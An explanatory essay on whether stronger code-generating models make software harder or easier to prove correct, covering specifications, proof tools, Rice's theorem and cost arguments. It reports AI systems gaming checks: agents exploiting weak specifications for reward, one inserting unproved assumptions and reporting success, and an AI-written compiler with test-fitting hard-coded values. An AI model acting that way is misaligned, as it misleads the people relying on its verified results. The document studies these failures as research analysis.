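# Capability and verifiability in AI code generation

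## What it means to prove generated code correct

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property on every input its assumptions cover. For decades only a small group of specialists practised it, because writing the proofs by hand took an enormous amount of work. Large language models have changed this, because they write a growing share of the world's software, usually with no guarantee that it works, and the stronger ones can now write proofs as well.

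The debate over code-generating models concerns two qualities. Capability is how well a model writes code that does the requested task, which researchers usually measure with tests. Verifiability is how far a machine can prove that the code meets a statement of its purpose that people can judge. Researchers disagree about whether improving one means giving up some of the other. Understanding the disagreement requires a few ideas from logic and programming, and one small exercise can introduce most of them.

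### A small problem and its specification

LeetCode 34 is an exercise from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The program receives an array of whole numbers in non-decreasing order and a target value. It must return the positions of the target's first and last occurrences, counting from 0, or [−1, −1] if the target is absent. *34. Find First and Last Position of Element in Sorted Array*, a version of the problem for users of the Julia programming language, includes the sample array [5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 10]. The right answer is [3, 4] for target 8 and [−1, −1] for target 6.

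A specification turns a description of what a program should do into mathematics. In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) write it as a pair (P, Q). The precondition P is what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition Q is what its output must satisfy. A proof of correctness shows that, on every input satisfying P, the program (called the implementation) stops and returns an output satisfying Q. A proof checker is a small program that accepts or rejects the finished proof.

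Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems with checked proofs, give a full specification for LeetCode 34. Write a for the array, n for its length and t for the target. The precondition has three parts:

- The array is not too long: 0 ≤ n ≤ 100,000.
- The target and every element lie between −10⁹ and 10⁹.
- The array is in order: a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever 0 ≤ i ≤ j < n.

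The postcondition is longer. The table below lists its requirements for a result [r₀, r₁], with i ranging over the positions in the array. The last column shows whether each requirement holds for a plainly wrong answer, [−9, −8], when the target is present.

| Requirement | In symbols | Does [−9, −8] meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The result has two entries | length of result = 2 | Yes |
| Each entry is −1 or non-negative | (r₀ = −1 or r₀ ≥ 0) and (r₁ = −1 or r₁ ≥ 0) | No |
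| If t is absent, both entries are −1 | (∀i: a[i] ≠ t) ⇒ r₀ = r₁ = −1 | Yes: t is present |
| If r₀ is −1, t is absent | r₀ = −1 ⇒ (∀i: a[i] ≠ t) | Yes: r₀ is not −1 |
| A non-negative r₀ marks the first occurrence | r₀ ≥ 0 ⇒ r₀ < n and a[r₀] = t and (r₀ = 0 or a[r₀ − 1] < t) | Yes: r₀ is negative |
| A non-negative r₁ marks the last occurrence | r₁ ≥ 0 ⇒ r₁ < n and a[r₁] = t and (r₁ = n − 1 or a[r₁ + 1] > t) | Yes: r₁ is negative |
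| Both entries are −1 or neither is | r₀ = −1 ⇔ r₁ = −1 | Yes: neither is −1 |
| The first position does not come after the last | r₀ ≥ 0 ⇒ r₀ ≤ r₁ | Yes: r₀ is negative |

Together, these requirements allow exactly one answer for each valid input. If the target t is present, r₀ cannot be −1, so it must be a non-negative position that holds t and has no t just before it. A sorted array has only one such position. The same reasoning determines r₁. If t is absent, the answer must be [−1, −1].

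The original specification lacked the requirement that each entry be −1 or non-negative, and it accepted [−9, −8] when Xie and colleagues tested their postconditions against deliberately wrong answers. As the table shows, most of the other requirements have the form "if A, then B", which is true whenever A is false. [−9, −8] makes every one of those conditions false, so no requirement rules it out. A program that returned [−1, −1] for an absent target and [−9, −8] for a present one could have been proved correct against the original specification, and a checker would have been right to accept the proof, even though one run on the sample array exposes the fault. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, accordingly treats whether code matches its specification as entirely separate from whether the specification is the one people wanted.

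### How one proof covers every input

The VeriContest implementation runs two binary searches, one for each end of the range. The search for the left end keeps two markers, lo and hi, which start at 0 and n. While lo is less than hi, the program computes a midpoint, mid = lo + (hi − lo)/2, rounded down. If a[mid] is smaller than the target, lo moves to mid + 1. Otherwise, hi moves to mid. On the sample array with target 8, the pair (lo, hi) goes from (0, 6) to (0, 3), then to (2, 3) and (3, 3), and the search stops at position 3.

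Tracing those steps shows nothing about the next array, and the loop may run a different number of times on each one. The standard way around this is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. For the left-hand search it is:

(∀i < lo: a[i] < t) and (∀i ≥ hi: a[i] ≥ t)

The invariant is that everything before lo is smaller than the target and everything from hi onward is at least as large. At the start, lo is 0 and hi is n, so both ranges are empty and the invariant holds. If it holds before a pass and a[mid] is smaller than the target, then everything before mid is smaller too, because the array is sorted, so lo can move to mid + 1 without breaking the invariant. The other branch works the same way. Each pass also shrinks the gap between lo and hi, so the loop must end, and when it does, lo equals hi. Everything before that position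 is smaller than the target and everything from it onward is at least as large, so if the target occurs, its first occurrence is there. The argument doesn't depend on the particular array, so it holds for every sorted array.

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with known answers. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing is good at revealing bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception when a function has finitely many possible inputs, because testing every one of them proves the function correct. LeetCode 34 has finitely many possible inputs, since its precondition limits both the length of the array and the size of its elements, but arrays of two elements alone give about 4 × 10²⁷ combinations of array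 and target. The problems in VeriContest have a median of about 270 tests with correct answers.

A proof holds only under its assumptions, and binary search is the best-known example. Jon Bentley, the author of the textbook *Programming Pearls*, proved a binary search correct and then tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program was broken. It used the usual formula for the midpoint, (l + r)/2. As *a survey of binary search* recounts, the sum l + r can overflow on a very large array, meaning that it exceeds the largest number the machine's integer type can hold. The proof was correct for mathematical integers, which have no largest value, but not for the machine's integers. People have argued since over whether the fault belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. The VeriContest code avoids the overflow by using lo + (hi − lo)/2. Its verification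 tool, Verus, also rejects a program unless it can rule out arithmetic overflow.

### Safety properties and functional correctness

A program is functionally correct if it does everything its specification requires. Many useful proofs establish only a safety property, which states that something bad never happens, such as a crash or a read from memory outside the array. For the left-hand search, proving that mid always lies between 0 and n − 1 is enough to rule out such reads. That proof does not require the array to be sorted, and the program could still return the wrong positions.

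Much current work on generated code revives an older idea based on safety properties. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted source. The recipient publishes a safety policy, a formal account of what foreign programs may do. The supplier writes the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and ships the proof with the code. The recipient's computer uses the code and the policy to work out exactly what must be proved, then checks that the attached proof establishes it. The program can then run any number of times with no further checks. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already described the method for an operating system kernel that accepts untrusted programs.

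The scheme is appealing because the recipient has to trust only a simple checking program and the soundness of the policy. The supplier has to find the proof, which may be hard. Most tampering with the code or the proof makes the check fail, and if an altered package still passes, its code is safe too. But passing the check doesn't show that the program is useful. Necula's worked example is an assembly-language routine that adds up the numbers in a list. Its postcondition requires only that the result be an integer, so a routine that always returned zero would pass.

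In verified code generation, a model produces a program together with a machine-checked proof. Li and colleagues see this as the same arrangement, with a language model as the supplier. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker examines whatever it produces. The hard part is then constructing the proof.

### Who writes the steps

Two families of tools support this work: proof assistants and automated verifiers. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), the author writes the proof as a script of steps, and a proof checker called the kernel checks the result. With an automated verifier such as Dafny or Verus, the author annotates the program with its precondition, postcondition and loop invariants. The tool converts these annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove or refute them automatically. F* falls between the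 two families because people write proofs in it, but it passes many of the steps to a solver.

The VeriContest solution to LeetCode 34 is a Verus program, so the programmer had to supply the invariant, while the solver did much of the routine reasoning about inequalities. According to the Verus guide, the solver can often prove simple facts about integers or true-or-false values unaided. It usually cannot carry out a proof by induction, which proves a claim for lists of every length by showing that it carries over from each length to the next, so the programmer has to write the induction out. With a proof assistant, the user has to write more of the proof. However, the user has to trust only a small kernel, whereas a Verus user relies on the solver and on the translation into formulas.

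### Rice's theorem and the choice of program

No tool of either family can settle every case, because of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, as with "solves LeetCode 34".

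The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing had shown no algorithm can answer in general. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program solves LeetCode 34. For any program A and any input to it, write a new program T that runs A on that input, discards the result, and then performs a correct search on T's own array and target. T solves LeetCode 34 if A stops, but never returns anything if A runs forever. Running the tool on T would therefore reveal whether A stops, so no such tool can exist.

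The theorem only rules out a single algorithm that works for *every* program. One can still prove properties of a particular program, as the invariant argument above did for binary search. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about AI systems. It uses Rice's theorem to show that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always produces acceptable output, but stresses that this result is about arbitrary models. Designers can build any number of systems with guaranteed properties by starting from components proved to have those properties and combining them only through operations that preserve them.

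Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same theorem, that generality and certifiable safety conflict. But he too accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. He objects that when a system keeps rewriting itself, no algorithm can extend a certificate for the current version to whatever version comes next. For ordinary generated code, this means only that a changed program needs a new check and usually some new proof.

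Rice's theorem implies that a sound verifier must be incomplete, meaning it will fail to certify some correct programs. This can be a serious restriction for someone who has to verify existing code without changing it. Someone writing new code can choose among many programs that compute the same function, some of which are far easier to prove correct than others.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding the largest number in a non-empty list. One version is recursive. It compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and its proof follows the same pattern case by case. Another version, shorter and arguably more natural to a programmer, goes through the list while keeping track of the largest number seen so far. Its proof has to begin with a more general fact about what happens when the run starts from any number. The specification gives no indication of this fact,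 which is needed because of how the author chose to write the code.

Dijkstra had recommended exploiting this freedom in 1972. He wanted programmers to write only programs they could reason about, and to let program and proof "grow hand in hand" so that the needs of the proof would guide the design. He argued that this restriction still allowed realistic programs for every problem an algorithm can solve. He based that claim on experience and offered no proof, and it leaves open how fast those programs would be.

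### Three meanings of "tradeoff"

Arguments about whether capability and verifiability conflict tend to mix up claims about models, programs and budgets. Separating these claims is useful because evidence for one may not support another at all.

A tradeoff in skills means that a model writes code well but is poor at proving it correct. In May 2026, for example, Xie and colleagues asked models to produce a specification, code and proof for LeetCode 34 from the English description alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search, and Verus accepted its proof, but the proof showed only that the result has two entries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a much more demanding specification, and Verus rejected its proof at the step where the order of the array guarantees that everything up to mid is smaller than the target. Such failures are specific to particular models at a particular date,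 and better training may remove them.

A tradeoff in the code means that the program gives up speed or features so that someone can prove it correct. The postcondition for LeetCode 34 does not mention running time, so a plain linear scan of the array would satisfy it. Li and colleagues note that a scan is much easier to verify than a binary search. On 100,000 elements it may need 100,000 comparisons, while one binary search needs about 17. They also found that models sometimes met specifications without a speed requirement by writing impractical programs, including exponential-time ones, and they added explicit instructions about the algorithm to their own tests. Programs can also lose features, because Verus supports only part of Rust. Xie and colleagues left out problems that needed floating-point arithmetic or data structures such as priority queues. A more skilled model would have less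 reason to use the scan, but Verus would still lack floating-point support.

A proof takes time and money that could have gone elsewhere, even though the code itself may be as good as ever. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a post by one of the developers of the verified compiler CertiRocq, reports that the proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years, and that of the seL4 operating system kernel about twenty. In February 2026 the post's author had Claude Opus 4.6 write a 7,800-line proof about one stage of CertiRocq, which took roughly 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, since it was adapting a technique from the earlier proof and received hints when it got stuck. Still, the saving in labour was large, and the compiler stage itself was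 unchanged.

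## The case that code generation and proof pull apart

Some researchers expect the gap between the code models can write and the code that can be proved correct to widen as models improve. The strongest case for this combines four arguments, though no single author makes them all: models learn mainly from tests, so their proof skill lags; verifiers accept only part of the language that working programmers use; people cannot write specifications as fast as models write code; and a model rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to prove less. Better training or tools could remove some of these conflicts.

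### Tests as the training target

The argument about training comes from *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a 2026 position paper by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, written mostly at Stanford University. Developers tune their models to the benchmarks used to compare them, and the prominent coding benchmarks score programs by running tests. Training for these benchmarks gives a wrong program that passes the tests the same reward as a correct one, and gives no reward for a proof.

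Better tests would help, but Amrollahi and colleagues doubt that they can close the gap. Benchmark makers have tried repeatedly. An expanded version of HumanEval, an early set of short programming exercises, exposed errors in about a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests, but it still has a finite number of tests. If a bug affects a fraction ε of inputs and a tester draws k inputs at random, the faulty program passes every test with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. A thousand random tests would miss a bug that affects one input in 10,000 about 90% of the time. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that carefully chosen tests do better on familiar kinds of bug, but such tests can still miss unfamiliar ones.

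The team measured the gap by having Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write Lean functions from formal specifications. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Verina (189 tasks) and VeriBench (153). When a program compiled and passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, the model had up to 50 more to prove the program wrong with a counterexample.

| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
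|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tests, proved correct | 29 (15%) | 35 (19%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Passed tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed tests, nothing proved | 113 (60%) | 101 (53%) | 59 (39%) | 43 (28%) |
| Failed a test | 10 (5%) | 8 (4%) | 61 (40%) | 52 (34%) |
| Did not compile | 37 (20%) | 45 (24%) | 32 (21%) | 57 (37%) |

On Verina, Opus 4.6 could prove about a fifth of its own test-passing programs and GPT-5.1 about a quarter. A smaller trial tested successive Claude and OpenAI models, from early 2025 to April 2026, on 20 Verina tasks. Their test scores rose to or near 100%, while their proof scores stayed in single digits.

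These results show that the models were much worse at proving than at coding, but not that the tests passed incorrect programs. Neither model found a counterexample, and Amrollahi and colleagues grant that most of the unproved programs are probably correct. Tests seem less reliable on larger tasks. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined patches that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for real software projects and found flaws in about a quarter of those that passed every hidden test.

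The Stanford experiment does not show that training on tests caused the gap, because it included no model trained any other way. It also limited each reply to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), or a few pages of text. Opus 4.6 did write the long CertiRocq proof when it had days to work and some hints.

Another likely cause is that models have few proofs to learn from. *AxDafny* (2026), which presents an agent for writing verified Dafny programs, found about 400 million Python files on GitHub and 120,000 Dafny files. Developers often help models with a rare language by translating examples from a common one, but *Formal Disco* (2026) points out that verified code also needs specifications and proofs, and far fewer of those exist to translate. Some coding skill still seems to carry over to proofs. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) lists only eight systems in a nearly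 complete collection of open-source projects verified with Verus, yet reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes good Verus proofs, probably because it is so good at Rust.

Results also depend on the choice of tool. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, models did better in Dafny than in Verus or Lean. In Verus they made syntax errors because they had to follow both Rust's rules and the verifier's. In Lean they often cited theorems that do not exist. If coding and proving conflicted in principle, the conflict should not depend this much on notation.

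Training models on proof provides more direct evidence. If the two skills competed, that training should fail or make the code worse. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that both skills improved in Alibaba's open Qwen models. With a verifier's feedback as the reward, the share of unseen Dafny tasks that ended in a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. When the agent also had to repair real Python projects, the share of its repairs that passed the projects' own tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. These results refute the claim that the skills conflict in principle, at least for models and tasks of this size. They don't refute the narrower claim that training on tests alone improves coding faster than proving. That claim would be wrong if a model trained only on tests improved at both equally fast.

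### Languages cut down for proof

Proof tools usually accept only part of a programming language. SPARK, for example, is a subset of Ada for safety-critical software. *Language Restrictions*, published by AdaCore, the company that develops SPARK's tools, lists what Ada programmers must give up to use it. The list supports an argument against verified code generation, though AdaCore does not make that argument. A model restricted to the provable subset loses features that programmers use every day.

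Much of the difficulty comes from aliasing, where two names refer to the same piece of memory. Suppose a verifier has established that y is 5, and the program then sets x to 7. If x and y name the same location, y is now 7 too; otherwise it is still 5. The verifier must either prove that x and y are separate or discard its earlier result about y. With 20 names that might overlap, there are 190 pairs to check. SPARK forbids aliasing and allows pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, only under an ownership rule that, at any moment, lets either one pointer write to a piece of memory or several read it.

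Functions with side effects cause a similar problem, because they change something besides returning a result. In the expression f(x) + g(x), if f alters a variable that g reads, the answer may depend on which function runs first. Specifications also treat functions as mathematical functions, so f(x) must have the same value each time it appears. SPARK therefore confines functions with side effects to a few places. It also excludes controlled types, for which the compiler inserts calls that don't appear in the source code. When a proof about such a call fails, the tool can't point the programmer to a line of code.

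Even permitted features differ in how hard they are to verify. In *Diversifying to Verify* (July 2026), Yu and Martins had a language model write four programs for each of 73 small tasks, using either arrays or lists and either loops or recursion, and checked them with the Why3 verifier. Array code must be proved to stay within bounds, and a loop needs an invariant covering every variable it updates. After two rounds of repair, 154 of the 292 programs verified. At least one program verified for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for the best single style. Being able to choose a style therefore helped a little, but none of the four programs verified for the other 24 tasks.

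The history of these tools suggests that many restrictions are temporary. SPARK had no pointers until its designers adopted the ownership rule, and AdaCore says it may relax other restrictions as the technology advances. Rust programmers already follow ownership rules, whether or not they want proofs, and Verus relies on those rules to ignore most aliasing. Verus' *Supported Rust Features* says a missing feature might be "genuinely hard" to support or just a low priority.

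Rice's theorem means that a verifier will reject some correct programs, but the argument depends on whether a provable program can do the same job equally well. Researchers could test this by taking ordinary programs that use features outside the verifiable subset of a language and asking a strong model to rewrite them within it. The argument fails if the rewritten programs are as fast and do as much as the originals, and is stronger if they are still slower or do less after serious effort.

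### Code without a statement of purpose

A model can write a program in seconds, but someone still has to decide what the program is for. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that appeared twice. Either program could come with a perfect proof, and only the user knows which one is right. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, worries that models now produce code faster than people can review it. SRLabs, a security consultancy, describes the same problem in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*. It sees the greatest danger in code that decides who may log in or approve a payment, because AI-written code of this kind often comes without an explanation of its purpose that a person has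 vouched for.

Livshits extends the argument in *The Specification Spectrum* with what he calls "specification inversion". Proving an entire system correct requires a complete specification, which for a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Programmers who write code by hand work out what it should do as they go, but whoever writes a complete specification must do all that thinking at the start, and a faster code generator doesn't shorten it. Livshits adds that a verified core must still work with unverified databases, caches and open-source libraries.

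Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, finds a specification vastly easier to write than a proof. This seems to contradict Livshits, but both can be right because Kleppmann is comparing the specification with a handwritten proof and Livshits is comparing it with the code. If models make both proofs and code easy to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part.

Some systems may have no complete specification. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, the research company Galois describes several years of work formalising PDF. Programs that read PDFs try to open damaged files, and each repairs them a little differently, so for most files in a large collection nobody could say whether they were valid. The finished specification matched neither how real PDF readers behave nor any agreed standard of correctness. Galois expects easier proofs to bring verified compilers and operating system kernels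 quickly. It then expects progress to stall, because even Claude can't work out for people what they want their software to do.

This limits complete specifications, but it is weaker evidence for a tradeoff between capability and verifiability. If nobody can say what a web browser should do with a strange page, a test can't check whether it does the right thing either. Safety properties also require much less agreement than complete specifications. Galois' own example is the Rust compiler, which rules out memory errors in any program written in the safe part of the language, whatever the program's purpose. Greater coding ability increases the amount of code without a specification, but it doesn't make any given program harder to specify.

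The *SWE-Proof* results of September 2026 are mixed on whether models can supply the missing specifications. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 real software issues to fix. It resolved 95.1% of them when given a correct formal specification, compared with 85.0% unaided. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. The correct specifications came from a process that had access to the known fix, which an agent at work would not have, although further checks rejected any specification that gave the fix away. The improvement with correct specifications counts against a conflict in principle between capability and verifiability. Livshits's position is still supported, for that model at that date, because the model gained nothing from specifications it wrote itself.

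People may not have to write the whole specification themselves. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The exercises were small, and the users' answers amounted to a handful of tests, far short of a full specification. Livshits's argument would be seriously weakened if an agent could draft faithful specifications for real projects and users could approve them faster than they could review the code.

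### The reward for proving less

Suppose developers reward an agent whenever a verifier accepts its proof. The agent can earn more reward by getting better at proving or by proving something easier, and the verifier accepts the proof either way. The first specification of LeetCode 34 accidentally allowed a wrong answer, and an agent rewarded for accepted proofs benefits from such mistakes.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, gives an example of this incentive in practice. Tan's first model scored 53.9% on unseen tasks, partly because it had learned to exploit weak specifications. After he removed the weak tasks, a new run on a harder set ended at 9.7%. He concludes that a verifier removes the need to train a separate judge but moves the design of the reward "into the formal artifact", chiefly the specification.

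Stricter specifications also make training harder. Tan's method trains a model on the differences between several attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that K attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ. For four attempts, this is 87.5% when p is one half and about 4% when p is one in a hundred. Faithful specifications are harder to satisfy, so a weak model learns little from them, which gives developers a reason to prefer easier ones.

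The incentive is strongest when the agent writes both the statement and the proof. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, warns that an empty specification can earn a higher reward than a serious one whose proof fails. *Specula* (2026) describes the same incentive for agents that write formal models of existing systems.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team makes the general argument that every automatic check is a stand-in for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two because a stronger model finds more ways to pass the check without doing the job. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. Its experiments cover tests and automated judges, so applying the argument to formal proof is an inference. Still, this argument has the best claim to show that capability and verifiability conflict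 in principle, because it describes greater capability itself making an accepted result less trustworthy.

Developers can remove the crudest form of the incentive by fixing the specification before the agent starts, as Ma and colleagues do in their work on verifier rewards. They also score any change to the specification below an honest partial proof. The agent can still exploit flaws in the specification it receives, just as it can exploit gaps in a test suite. Amrollahi and colleagues think specifications are easier to check, because a reviewer can read one written statement instead of guessing the purpose of a test suite from its examples.

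The conflict therefore persists only where a specification differs from what people meant, and its size should be measurable by experiment. Researchers could train a series of increasingly strong models against the same fixed specifications, then have independent reviewers check whether the accepted programs do what their users wanted. If the share of accepted programs that fail this check held steady or fell as models got stronger, the Qwen Team's prediction would be wrong for formal proof. A rising share would be strong evidence that capability and verifiability conflict.

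## The case that stronger models make proof affordable

Many supporters of formal verification accept that models make mistakes and that they still code better than they prove. They nevertheless expect stronger models to make verified software more common, because a machine can check every step of a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Checking a proof is far cheaper and more reliable than finding one.
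2. Models are getting better at finding proofs.
3. A checker rejects wrong proofs, so a model's mistakes waste computation without making the accepted results less trustworthy.
4. Therefore, stronger models let people verify more software for the same money.

### Finding a proof and checking it

A checker goes through the steps of a finished proof, but the writer has to choose them. If a proof takes 20 steps and each offers 10 plausible moves, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences for a blind search to cover. A model that narrows each choice to two moves reduces that to about a million. Better tools can also shrink the search. Tactics are the commands that carry out proof steps, and Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, compares them to moves in a game. More powerful tactics make proofs shorter, and halving the number of steps would cut even the blind search to 10¹⁰ sequences.

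Checking a very large proof can still require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that compiling it failed for lack of memory until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Finding the proof took far more computation. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a model produced about six billion tokens in eleven days, which would cost roughly $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model.

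The difference between finding a proof and checking it is smaller for automated verifiers, because the solver repeats much of the search at each check. In the ImperialViolet blog post *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer complains that it is easy to write something that keeps a solver running for hours.

Checkers are reliable but not perfect. Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, Lean's kernel and a second checker both accepted a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers.

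### How good models are at finding proofs

In the original evaluation of the Verina benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini was the best general-purpose model on the proof tasks, solving 3.6% of them. Models specially trained to write proofs solved about 11%. By January 2026, Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.5, had roughly caught up with the specially trained models, according to *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026). It had 16 chances to revise each proof, while they had 64.

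Models do much better when people have already divided the work into suitable pieces. In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, Stérin (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 260 lemmas (intermediate results) from an existing Rocq proof about how long certain very small computers can run before they stop. The model proved 258 of them, and 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. It did far worse in the Stanford experiment on Verina, where it had to work in short replies without prepared lemmas.

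Choosing the right definitions and theorems is a large part of writing a proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the most frustrating problems in Lean often come from a wrong early decision about how to represent the data, and rarely from a single theorem. Fixing that decision means rewriting many definitions and proofs.

The ImperialViolet post gives an idea of the cost of proving properties of a small piece of ordinary software. In July 2026 its author wrote a Lean program to decompress Zstandard files. One function builds a decoding table from a list of probabilities, and the format's specification includes three sample tables for testing it. Several models could prove that *every* table the function produces has the right size and never sends the decoder to an invalid entry, along with two subtler properties that a fast decoder relies on. This took about 20 minutes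 and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, although the models had to change some of the code to make the proofs easier. The author warns that the effort may grow quickly in larger systems.

The theorem covers only the tables that the function returns, so a function that always reported failure would also satisfy it. Any of the three sample tables would reveal that fault.

### What a wrong proof costs

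Kleppmann thinks it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Some people who trust their checkers already work this way. In an example from Bernstein (2026), a model translated textbook proofs into HOL Light, a proof assistant that has survived unusually intense audits.

A little probability shows how much this depends on the check. Suppose each attempt produces a good program that passes with probability p, and a bad program that passes anyway with probability f. The model keeps trying, independently each time, until something passes. The probability that the accepted program is bad is

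f / (p + f)

If f is zero, every accepted program is good, even if the model is weak. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts just needs about a hundred attempts. But if f is one in a thousand, about 9% of that model's accepted programs are bad, compared with 0.2% for a model that succeeds half the time. The same formula applies to tests, usually with a larger f.

A stronger model therefore lowers costs and gives more trustworthy results, provided f doesn't rise along with p. The Qwen Team's argument about rewards implies that it will. One of the people betting on the question in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* also expects models trained against Lean to learn to cheat, as models trained by reward have often done elsewhere.

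Proof tools let authors assume a statement without proving it, which is useful in unfinished work but can also make cheating easy. *Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent that inserted such assumptions into SPARK code when it couldn't complete a proof, then reported success. The remedy was an instruction file that banned them. Lean can list the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, so a reviewer can usually catch this trick without reading the proof.

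Rejecting wrong proofs keeps out bad programs only when the specification is right, and mistakes in the specification are harder to catch, especially when it requires too little. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false. The real theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the equation holds when a, b and c are all zero. A model would fail every time it tried to prove this version, and somebody might investigate why. When a specification requires too little, like the original one for LeetCode 34, the model can prove it, so there is no failure to investigate.

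### The price of a proof and the price of a bug

Kleppmann's argument, from December 2025, is mainly about cost. In 2009 the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. That comes to 23 lines of proof, and half a day of a specialist's time, for every line of code. Kleppmann reasons that for most systems the bugs cost less than a proof would. Developers have even less reason to pay for one because the cost of bugs falls largely on users. His reasoning amounts to saying that a proof is worth buying when

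L > S + P + C

where L is the expected loss from the bugs it would rule out, S is the cost of the specification, P is the cost of finding the proof, and C is the cost of checking it.

Models reduce the work of proving code correct. When Kleppmann wrote, specialists still had to guide the models, but he expected proof writing to become fully automated. He also thinks that generated code increases the need for proof, because people would otherwise have to review it all. If a model could prove its code correct, he would prefer that code to handwritten code.

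Lowering P does not lower S. If the specification accounts for a fifth of the total cost, even free proofs can reduce the total by no more than a factor of five. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has already moved to specifying and modelling systems. Kleppmann anticipated this shift and suggested that models could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, with a manageable risk of losing subtleties. The *SWE-Proof* results give some reason to doubt this, since Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing from the specifications it wrote itself.

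Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, makes a more urgent version of the case in his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* He contrasts the speed of AI coding with the absence of proof, using the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic had a team of AI agents write in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux system and several major databases, but it also contains values hard-coded to satisfy its tests. Nobody was proving it correct, and de Moura judged that AI could not yet do so.

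At seL4's rate, proving 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years. That is probably far too high for a compiler, since the CompCert proof took about three, but even three person-years is much more than two weeks. The example also shows a limit to the general argument. Stronger models could increase the amount of verified software while its share of all software shrank, if they reduced the effort of writing code faster than the effort of proving it correct.

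De Moura wants developers to require a proof along with the code. He argues that this could save time, because a company that now spends months testing software for a new chip might need only hours. That is a forecast, and he has an interest in Lean's success. For the proofs to be trusted, he says, the checker should be small, open source and independent of whoever supplies the AI, and other people should write their own versions to cross-check it. In Lorica's interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), de Moura said that Lean had two verified checkers, with a third on the way.

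He also suggests that some specifications would be easier to write as slow, obviously correct programs. For LeetCode 34, this could be a program that scans the whole array and records the first and last positions of the target. A model would then write the binary search and prove that it gives the same answer as the scan on every sorted array. That specification would exclude [−9, −8] even if nobody had thought of that case. The method doesn't help with problems like reading damaged PDF files, where people disagree about what even a slow program should do.

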